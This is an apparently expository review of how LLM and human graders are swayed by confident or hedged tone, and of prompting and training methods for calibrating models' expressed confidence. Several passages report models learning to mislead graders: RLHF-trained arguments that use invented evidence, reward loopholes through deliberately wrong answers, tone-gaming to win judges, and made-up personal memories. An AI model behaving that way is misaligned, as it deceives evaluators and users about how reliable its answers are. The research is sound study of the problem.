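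| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Credit on the 60 checked questions | 42 | 39 |
| Credit on the other 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Total credit | 67 | 79 |

B now leads by 12 points when it should trail by 5, because B's score is 14 points too high and A's is 3 too low.

The grader's rule is reasonable for a model that hedges sensibly. Suppose only 5 of A's 15 hedged answers are right, compared with 23 of its 25 confident ones. A grader using the rule then judges 33 of A's 40 unchecked answers correctly, but only 26 of B's, because B's tone never changes. A grader who has learned from models like A that hedges signal errors will overrate models like B. A could also overtake B by deleting its hedges, which would raise its credit to 82 without making any more of its answers right.

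### Language models as graders

LLM judges can penalise hedges even when given the correct answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a common booster or hedge to each without changing its content, and people corrected any awkward wording. Each judge was then given the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer. The table shows how many of GPT-4's right answers the judges accepted.

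| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging also made most judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 47 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87 per cent when they were hedged, so it was stricter with any answer that sounded unsure.

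The researchers conclude that more capable judges are more robust. This holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 5. GPT-4 Turbo appears to favour hedged answers slightly, but its figures don't match the paper's breakdown by question set, where it accepted 84.5 per cent of the plain correct answers on Natural Questions and 81.0 per cent of the hedged ones.

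A second test, in which judges chose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, supports the conclusion better. When both responses were plain, Llama 3 8B chose the right one 77.0 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 46.8 per cent when only the right response had a hedge and rose to 94.1 per cent when only the wrong one did. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 93.3, 88.3 and 96.2 per cent.

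Lee and colleagues also produced a real reversal like the one between A and B. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8 per cent.

Some of the penalty may be legitimate, although human graders didn't apply it. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" made up about a fifth of the hedges, and a judge could reasonably treat "I don't know, but it's Astana" as a failure to answer. But when three groups of three people graded 100 answers with the reference answers in view, their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain and boosted answers and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones.

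Later studies found a similar bias in other kinds of grading. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models assess hedged and confident interview answers with identical technical content. Llama 70B didn't credit any of the hedged answers with a clear understanding, but it praised five of the confident ones for exceptional competency or deep understanding. These numbers are small, but a much larger test followed in 2026.

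In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 research papers submitted to a major AI conference, once in a confident style and once in a hedged one. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted any score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
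|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six judges favoured the confident version. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed their decisions, only because they scored almost every paper well above the threshold. A judge can agree closely with people and still be influenced by tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident versions, even though its scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another.

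Most of this effect looks like a penalty for heavy hedging, though the paper describes it as a reward for confident rhetoric. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, compared with 1.9 in the originals. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, but adding boosters to the hedged versions didn't reliably raise them. Reward models show a similar penalty for hedging.

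### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it comes with plausible reasons. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and an answer, with or without an explanation. The judges had no reference answer and were supposed to check the answer against the picture.

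| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

To find out whether explanations changed the judges' ability to tell right from wrong or only their willingness to accept, the researchers used signal detection theory:

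$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\bigr]$$

The two $R$ terms are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a lower bar for acceptance. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84.

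The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the additional right answers they accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones. But the scores they awarded rose considerably. The set contained 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones, so a model that gave them all would deserve 47 per cent. At the judges' average acceptance rates, it would have received 67 per cent for the bare answers and 78 per cent for the same answers with plain justifications.

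More persuasive wording made no difference, on average, to how many wrong answers judges accepted. Across 41 persuasion techniques, ratings of how rhetorical the arguments sounded did not correlate with that number. Generic explanations made judges slightly less willing to accept answers, so specific reasons seem to be what persuaded them. Explanations affected openly available judges much more than most proprietary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

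### People as graders

People can make similar mistakes when they don't have an answer key. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make five chatbots respond assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Outputs with errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with errors, according to researchers |
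|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors about three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference they found between the two styles could be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error rates for assertive outputs is too large to be due to chance.

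The crowdworkers could have checked the claims, since their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for examining two outputs for several kinds of error, so they had little reason to look up every claim. Giving graders the means to verify an answer may not help if checking isn't worth their time. The experiment also didn't hold content fixed. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

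*Critical or Compliant*, the 2025 study of moral rationales, is a more direct successor because it changed the tone and kept the reasoning the same. It also found that readers reported fewer errors when the tone was confident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human preferences, when graders miss errors. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each one. Training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a general-purpose one. The model's accuracy barely improved. Its arguments became more convincing partly through selective or invented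 evidence, so tone was at most part of the reason.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the original study's results show what ordinary preference training does. They found that the reward models were never given the passages and so could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The language model received extracts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When they gave both models the full passages and used a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only the version with the general-purpose reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

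Their criticism seriously weakens the claim about ordinary training, but it makes the experiment a good example of grading without verification. The reward model couldn't check anything, so the language model learned to produce arguments that sounded right. Those arguments also misled people who had too little time to check them.

### How should hedged answers count?

Even a grader who knows that the capital is Astana has to decide how to mark "It's probably Astana". That decision can affect a model's score as much as its answers do. Suppose A hedges only the 15 answers in the earlier example, 5 of which are right, and the grader can now check every answer.

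| Rule for hedged answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge and mark the content | 70% | 65% |
| Count them as wrong | 65% | 65% |
| Leave them out and mark the rest | 76% | 65% |

The best way to measure what a model knows is to ignore hedging when grading its answers, as Lee and colleagues do. But this gives a model no credit for hedging where it should, so tone needs a separate score. *Jagged Judges* (2026) makes this separation, using one set of instructions to classify hedging and another to decide whether a model complied with a request. Under the second set, the judge must treat caveats and uncertainty as having "no bearing on compliance".

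Counting hedged answers as wrong discourages models from admitting doubt. But if evaluators exclude hedged answers, a model could score 100 per cent by hedging everything except its surest answer. Evaluators who do this should also report how many answers the model gave without hedging.

Another option is to convert the wording into a probability and use the Brier score, where lower is better. If "likely" counts as 0.70 and a plain assertion as 0.95, a right answer scores 0.09 with the hedge and 0.0025 without it. A wrong answer scores 0.49 with the hedge and 0.90 without it. The hedge therefore gives a better expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 0.825, the midpoint of 0.70 and 0.95. This method rewards well-placed doubt, but the result depends on how accurately a judge can rate the tone of each answer.

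An answer that hedges throughout is harder to mark. "It may be Astana, though some would say Almaty" contains the right city, so a grader who only looks for that name will give it full credit. A reasonable rule is to count such a response as an answer only if it clearly favours one option, and otherwise to count it as a refusal. Refusals also need reporting. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and the researchers left the refusals out of the main comparison. If the chatbots refused the requests they would have handled worst, the remaining cautious outputs would look better than they should.

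If models were scored only on calibration, B could gain an advantage by using the same tone for every answer. If B opened every answer with "likely", counted as 0.70, its expected calibration error would be only 0.05. A's would be 0.18 if its plain answers counted as 0.95 and its hedged ones as 0.50. But A's tone would have an AUROC of 0.63, while B's would stay at 0.50.

### Designing a fairer test

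The most direct way to test a grader for bias is to rewrite an answer in a different tone, keep its content fixed and compare the verdicts. Keeping the content fixed takes work. In an example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the rewrite describes a method that preserves a paper's content as only "seeking to preserve" it, which a reviewer could fairly read as a weaker claim. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the model to preserve the meaning, but someone still has to check that it did.

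*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, offers a useful check. A judge compares the certainty of the original and the rewrite twice, in opposite orders, and the comparison counts as consistent only if both verdicts agree. Researchers also need to check that the altered answers sound natural. One altered answer in the study by Lee and colleagues states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge might mark it down just for bad English.

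Graders should also mark unchanged answers more than once, because some verdicts change even when the answer doesn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash's review scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Many of its changed decisions were therefore probably noise, and the 5-point difference between the two directions is a better guide to its bias. The extra marking adds work to a test that already requires several versions of every answer.

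Grading the answer before showing the explanation prevents plausible reasons from influencing the grade. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges who saw only the answer rejected more wrong answers, but they also rejected 23 per cent of the right ones, compared with about 12 per cent when they saw an explanation. The reasoning then needs a separate grade, because judges can overlook bad reasoning when the answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests for this bias, among others, and calls it "fallacy oversight". Grading the reasoning takes longer than checking an answer against a key, and often requires an expert.

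Letting a judge gather its own evidence should reduce its reliance on tone, but it may still defer to someone who sounds authoritative. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed for themselves that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. The judge that had seen a false assessment attributed to an expert failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

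Reporting calibration and discrimination together exposes a constant tone like B's, but it may leave no single best model, since one can be better calibrated and another better at signalling its errors. Discrimination is also hard to measure when a model makes few mistakes. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly has only three wrong answers to compare with the rest, so a much larger test may be necessary.

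Researchers should test models both with and without a request to express uncertainty. The ordinary prompt shows the tone that most users see, and the request shows whether the model can hedge usefully. The results can differ greatly, as they did for some of the models Yona and colleagues tested in 2024. Running both doubles the number of answers to grade. It also complicates the comparison, because a request for caution can change the length, accuracy and number of refusals as well as the tone.

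## Can models be made to sound as sure as they should?

Prompting and training can both change how sure a model sounds. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the tone should match, and researchers disagree about that.

### What should the tone match?

Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on hallucinations that a model's tone should match its intrinsic confidence. Most calibration research tries instead to match confidence to how often the model is right. Other researchers judge wording by whether it leads people to believe an answer to the right degree.

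Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Kazakhstan 20 times and it answers Almaty 19 times. When it is this consistent on questions about capitals that have moved, it is right 70 per cent of the time. Most people read "likely" as a chance of about 70 per cent, but this model's readers tend to trust computers, so they read it as 85 per cent when the model uses it.

| What the tone should match | Target | Suitable wording |
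|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic confidence | 0.95 | "It's almost certainly Almaty." |
| How often such answers are right | 0.70 | "It's likely to be Almaty." |
| What these readers should conclude | 0.70 in the reader's mind | "I'm not sure, but it may be Almaty." |

The same wording would suit all three if the model's intrinsic confidence were perfectly calibrated and readers took its words at their usual value.

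A faithful tone is the easiest to check, because anyone can do it by asking the model again, without knowing the right answer. Matching tone to accuracy requires answers marked right or wrong, and the match may not hold on other subjects. Matching tone to readers' conclusions also requires readers to test the wording on, and wording that suits one audience may mislead another.

Yona and colleagues also argue that a faithful tone is useful. They propose calling an error a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Refusing to answer would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 right answers, whereas hedging keeps the right answers and warns people that some of the 100 may be wrong. The researchers compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. This is a good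 argument for hedging over refusing, but it assumes that the model is calibrated as well as faithful. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same hedge would still match the model's intrinsic confidence but would mislead people about how likely each answer is to be right.

### Asking models to reflect on their confidence

The simplest way to change a model's tone is with a prompt. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Asking them to express uncertainty helped, but the wording of the request made little difference. The researchers then tested five models with 12 strategies that were more elaborate, such as giving the model a persona or promising it a reward. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped most consistently, raising the five models' average scores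 by 0.02 to 0.08.

Their own method, also called MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions for another. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet follows a master prompt to write a calibration prompt, which becomes part of the standing instructions that the tested model receives before each question. There are three kinds of calibration prompt. The first instructs the model to write down thoughts about its own certainty before it answers, the second describes the model as an agent that is highly aware of its own confidence, and the third adds examples of hedges to that description. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

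The table shows cMFG scores on PopQA. Where there are two figures, they are for prompts written by the two generator models.

| Model | Simple request for uncertainty | Examples of hedges only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
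| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Across all the question sets, the combined prompts raised models' average scores by up to 0.24 over the simple request, with little change in accuracy. The examples of hedges alone produce between half and just over three quarters of the gain in this table. The description of self-awareness also helps, but less than Liu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it is crucial.

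The scores also don't show whether the models hedge in the right places, since a model that always sounded 50 per cent sure would score 0.75, as high as the best result here. Liu and Cohan later found that such prompts made the meanings of different hedges less distinct, which adds to this concern.

People preferred the MetaFaith answers 83 per cent of the time to answers given when a model was simply asked to express uncertainty, though the paper's abstract calls these the "original generations". The result therefore doesn't address the objection that users prefer decisive answers to hedged ones. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can hedge only the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code, and state the rest plainly.

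Liu and colleagues also tested three older calibration methods on four models and four question sets:

- Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single setting, raised the cMFG score in 8 of 16 cases and lowered it in 5.
- Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to list facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, scored between 0.17 and 0.29.
- SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words in an answer, scored between 0.10 and 0.17.

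The simple request alone had scored between 0.51 and 0.62. These methods would not be expected to help, because they aim to make confidence match accuracy. A method can better estimate whether an answer is right without changing the answer's wording.

The size of the apparent harm is harder to believe. If each answer makes one claim and all ten confidence bins contain answers, the lowest possible score is 0.20, even for a tone that is as wrong as possible at every level of confidence, yet every SAR score is lower. Counting empty bins as zero could explain this, and could also explain some of the odd scores elsewhere in the paper.

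### Rewarding an honest number

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt, and most recent work trains stated confidence, because a number is easy to score. Suppose a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. If the penalty is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

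The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is smallest when $q=p$. If the model has a 55 per cent chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.25 for stating 0.55 and 0.41 for stating 0.95. If the penalty were the absolute difference, not its square, the model would do best to state 1.0 whenever $p$ was above one half.

This penalty alone has a loophole, because a model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a right answer:

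$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, so it also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Guo and colleagues used the same reward in different notation.

Some penalties that encourage honesty would not work. A logarithmic penalty also favours $q=p$, but it has no upper limit. A model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it could get by deliberately answering wrongly.

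Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
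|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Improving the model's stated confidence barely reduced the accuracy of its answers. The model became much better at matching its average confidence to its accuracy, but improved less at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a model that always stated 62.1 per cent confidence. On other datasets, it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

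The same model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write such an analysis lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Writing about uncertainty seems to help mainly when training has also rewarded accurate confidence estimates.

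#### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before the reasoning trace and once after the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts. Its first confidence should be 0.6 every time, because it has seen only the question. Its second should be near 1 on the six successful attempts and near 0 on the four failures, if the trace makes clear whether the answer is right. The reward therefore compares the first confidence with the success rate over all attempts and the second with the outcome of that attempt.

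The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one on mathematics problems:

| Training | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
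| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. With the larger one, it produced hardly better calibration than the simpler reward and a slightly lower AUROC. Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each training run using the same problems on which they report these results, which probably makes all the methods look a little better than they are. Some of the competing methods were simplified versions of the originals.

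The 30-billion-parameter model that gave its confidence only before reasoning had a very low calibration error, but its AUROC was near chance, so its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Hedging every claim has the same problem, because it doesn't help readers tell which claims are likely to be wrong.

CALIBER carried over fairly well to some new subjects. On trivia questions, the smaller model's calibration error was 0.082, compared with 0.317 after training for right answers only. CALIBER did not carry over as well to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The larger model got only 5 per cent of them right, and its calibration error of 0.399 implies that its average confidence was between about 35 and 45 per cent.

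Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. The swap barely changed the smaller model's calibration on mathematics, but it increased calibration error for both models on all three new sets. This is reasonable evidence that each number should have its own target, at least when the subject changes.

#### Getting models to try lower numbers

Training by reward can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses before such training. The strength of the push towards a particular number is

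$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for that number, $\pi_i$ is how often the model states it, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers that the model states. Suppose the right confidence is 0.55 and the model states 0.95 in 999 tries out of 1,000 and 0.55 in the other. The push towards 0.55 is then 0.00016. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.04, or 250 times as strong.

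Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence figures before reward-based training begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the targets still average 0.6. The researchers then choose equal numbers of responses for each target value, because otherwise 61 per cent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence figures from all the chosen responses but learns the reasoning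 only from the right ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

They tested this with five kinds of reward-based training, on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. Calibration and discrimination improved on average in every case. With Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the other questions, while AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.02. Accuracy also rose slightly. CalibSFT alone was less successful, lowering AUROC on the other questions below the original model's. Even with both stages of training, calibration error was about twice as high on the other questions as on mathematics, the only subject in the training questions.

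### Does the rationale change along with the number?

The experiments with Damani and colleagues' reward, CALIBER and CalibSFT all scored the model's numerical confidence, and none of the reported gains covers the tone of the reasoning or the answer. A trained model could still write "It is definitely Almaty" and then add "Confidence: 0.55". Even if that number is well calibrated, it is little help to someone who reads only the explanation.

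Guo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their training for stated confidence left the reasoning largely unchanged, so its tone probably didn't change much either.

Another of the paper's results could point the other way. It reports that "epistemic" errors, meaning confident mistakes, fell from 92 per cent of wrong answers before training to 35 per cent after. But the paper describes two ways of identifying these errors, either by a stated confidence above 0.5 or by an LLM judge that reads the reasoning and ignores the number. If the judge sorted the errors, the reasoning itself must have changed, but if they were sorted by stated confidence, the drop is only another sign that stated confidence improved. The paper's stricter category, for confidence above 0.7, makes sense only when errors are sorted by stated confidence.

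Guo and colleagues' other experiment, which rewarded a special marker of uncertainty during reasoning, comes closer to putting doubt in the rationale. The first marker in a response could appear anywhere and wasn't concentrated near the end, so it could flag a doubtful step before the model settled on an answer. The researchers used the marker and a small classifier that read the model's activations to decide when to search for more information. After training, this triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before. About 83 per cent of the searches triggered were for wrong answers. A developer could perhaps replace the marker with "I'm not sure about this step", but that would need testing with readers.

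Another option is to rewrite the explanation to match a well-calibrated confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues found that rewriting a model's explanations to match its confidence helped people judge them. Their experiments used answer probabilities, so a score obtained through training might not work as well. Combining the two methods would be a natural next test.

### Training the wording on a listener

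Developers can reward a model's wording according to what a listener concludes from it, instead of starting with a number. They then don't have to decide in advance how sure "probably" sounds.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues train a model to write passages that help a reader make good forecasts. Using people or a large language model as the reader during training would be slow, so they use a smaller substitute. It extracts the possible answers to a question from the passage and assigns a probability to each, which is easy when the passage states the probabilities, such as 60 per cent for Almaty and 40 for Astana. Training rewards the model according to the quality of these forecasts and penalises it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The substitute may extract percentages well but not react to length or an authoritative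 tone as people do, so the method needs a separate test with human readers.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, concentrate on how sure an answer sounds. One model, the speaker, gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another model, the listener, decides whether to accept each answer. At first the listener kept relying on its own knowledge, so the researchers replaced the answer with a placeholder and left only the surrounding words. They then trained the speaker on pairs of its own responses, ranked like this:

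1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The ranking penalizes misplaced trust more than misplaced doubt. After training, the speaker hedged more on wrong answers and gave more detail with right ones. For the basic version of Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's judgments rose from 0.54 to 0.74. For some models, including the listener in training made much less difference. A chat version of Llama 3 8B reached 0.72 with this training and 0.71 with training that rewarded only right answers.

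The listener in these automatic tests was the same model that had guided the training, so the speaker might have adapted to that particular listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore asked five people to accept or reject answers to trivia questions, leaving out questions the people could answer themselves. Before training, people accepted 31 of 37 right answers and 32 of the other 42 responses. After training, they accepted 30 of 37 right answers and only 17 of the other 41 responses.

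Refusals may explain much of that improvement. On the automatic trivia test, the share of questions the model declined rose from 1 to 25 per cent, although none of its training examples were refusals. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 responses in the human test would be refusals, more than enough to account for the drop of 15. Refusing is still useful, because the model tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, but it isn't the same as giving an answer in a suitable tone.

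The caution also made answers less informative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27 to 55 per cent, but the share of informative ones fell from 99 to 90 per cent. A system that helps people choose a film might reasonably use a more lenient ranking than one that gives medical advice.

A more serious problem with rewarding a listener's conclusion is that the reward doesn't depend on how the listener reached it. Untrained models often made up personal memories to support their answers, such as seeing a film in the cinema. If an invented memory makes a listener accept a right answer, this training can reinforce the invention. The trained model also tended to stress how easy the questions were. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave December with 100 per cent confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh."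 The researchers admit that people might find this annoying.

Developers could instead fine-tune a model on examples of well-placed hedges. Yona and colleagues cite work on this by Eikema and colleagues (2025) as promising but point out that such examples can go out of date. If the model learns the capital of Kazakhstan during later training, an old example that hedges on Astana teaches it to express doubt it no longer has. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedges could then look sensible on a test without reflecting its confidence in each answer.

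### Should models use words or numbers?

Wang and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of words and numbers. They trained Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT and Damani and colleagues' reward, using different ways of expressing confidence:

| Format | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
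| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Probability with two decimals | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Finer scales separated right answers from wrong ones better, partly because three labels produce many ties. A model can't use them to show that it is slightly surer of one answer than another. Calibration error for the labels also depends on the probability researchers assign to each. Without CalibSFT, the labels were better calibrated than two-decimal probabilities on the other questions (calibration error of 0.241 against 0.328), though their AUROC was lower.

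No people read these answers, so the comparison shows how much information a model can put into each format but not how much readers would understand. People disagree about how much confidence phrases such as "we believe" express. They can't disagree about "70 per cent" in quite that way, but they may think it is more precise than it is.

Words can also convey things that a single number can't. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might be unsure because the user could mean the country or the American state. It could say "It's Tbilisi if you mean the country", which is more useful than "50 per cent". Yona and colleagues argue that models should trace the source of their uncertainty and choose their words accordingly. Words can also express doubt about one claim in a long explanation, while a number at the end covers the whole explanation.

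For decisions that matter, it is probably best to use both a number for how sure the model is and words for what it is unsure about. The model or its developer should also explain what the number means. In the example at the start of this section, "95 per cent" is how often the model repeats its answer, and "70 per cent" is how often such answers are right.
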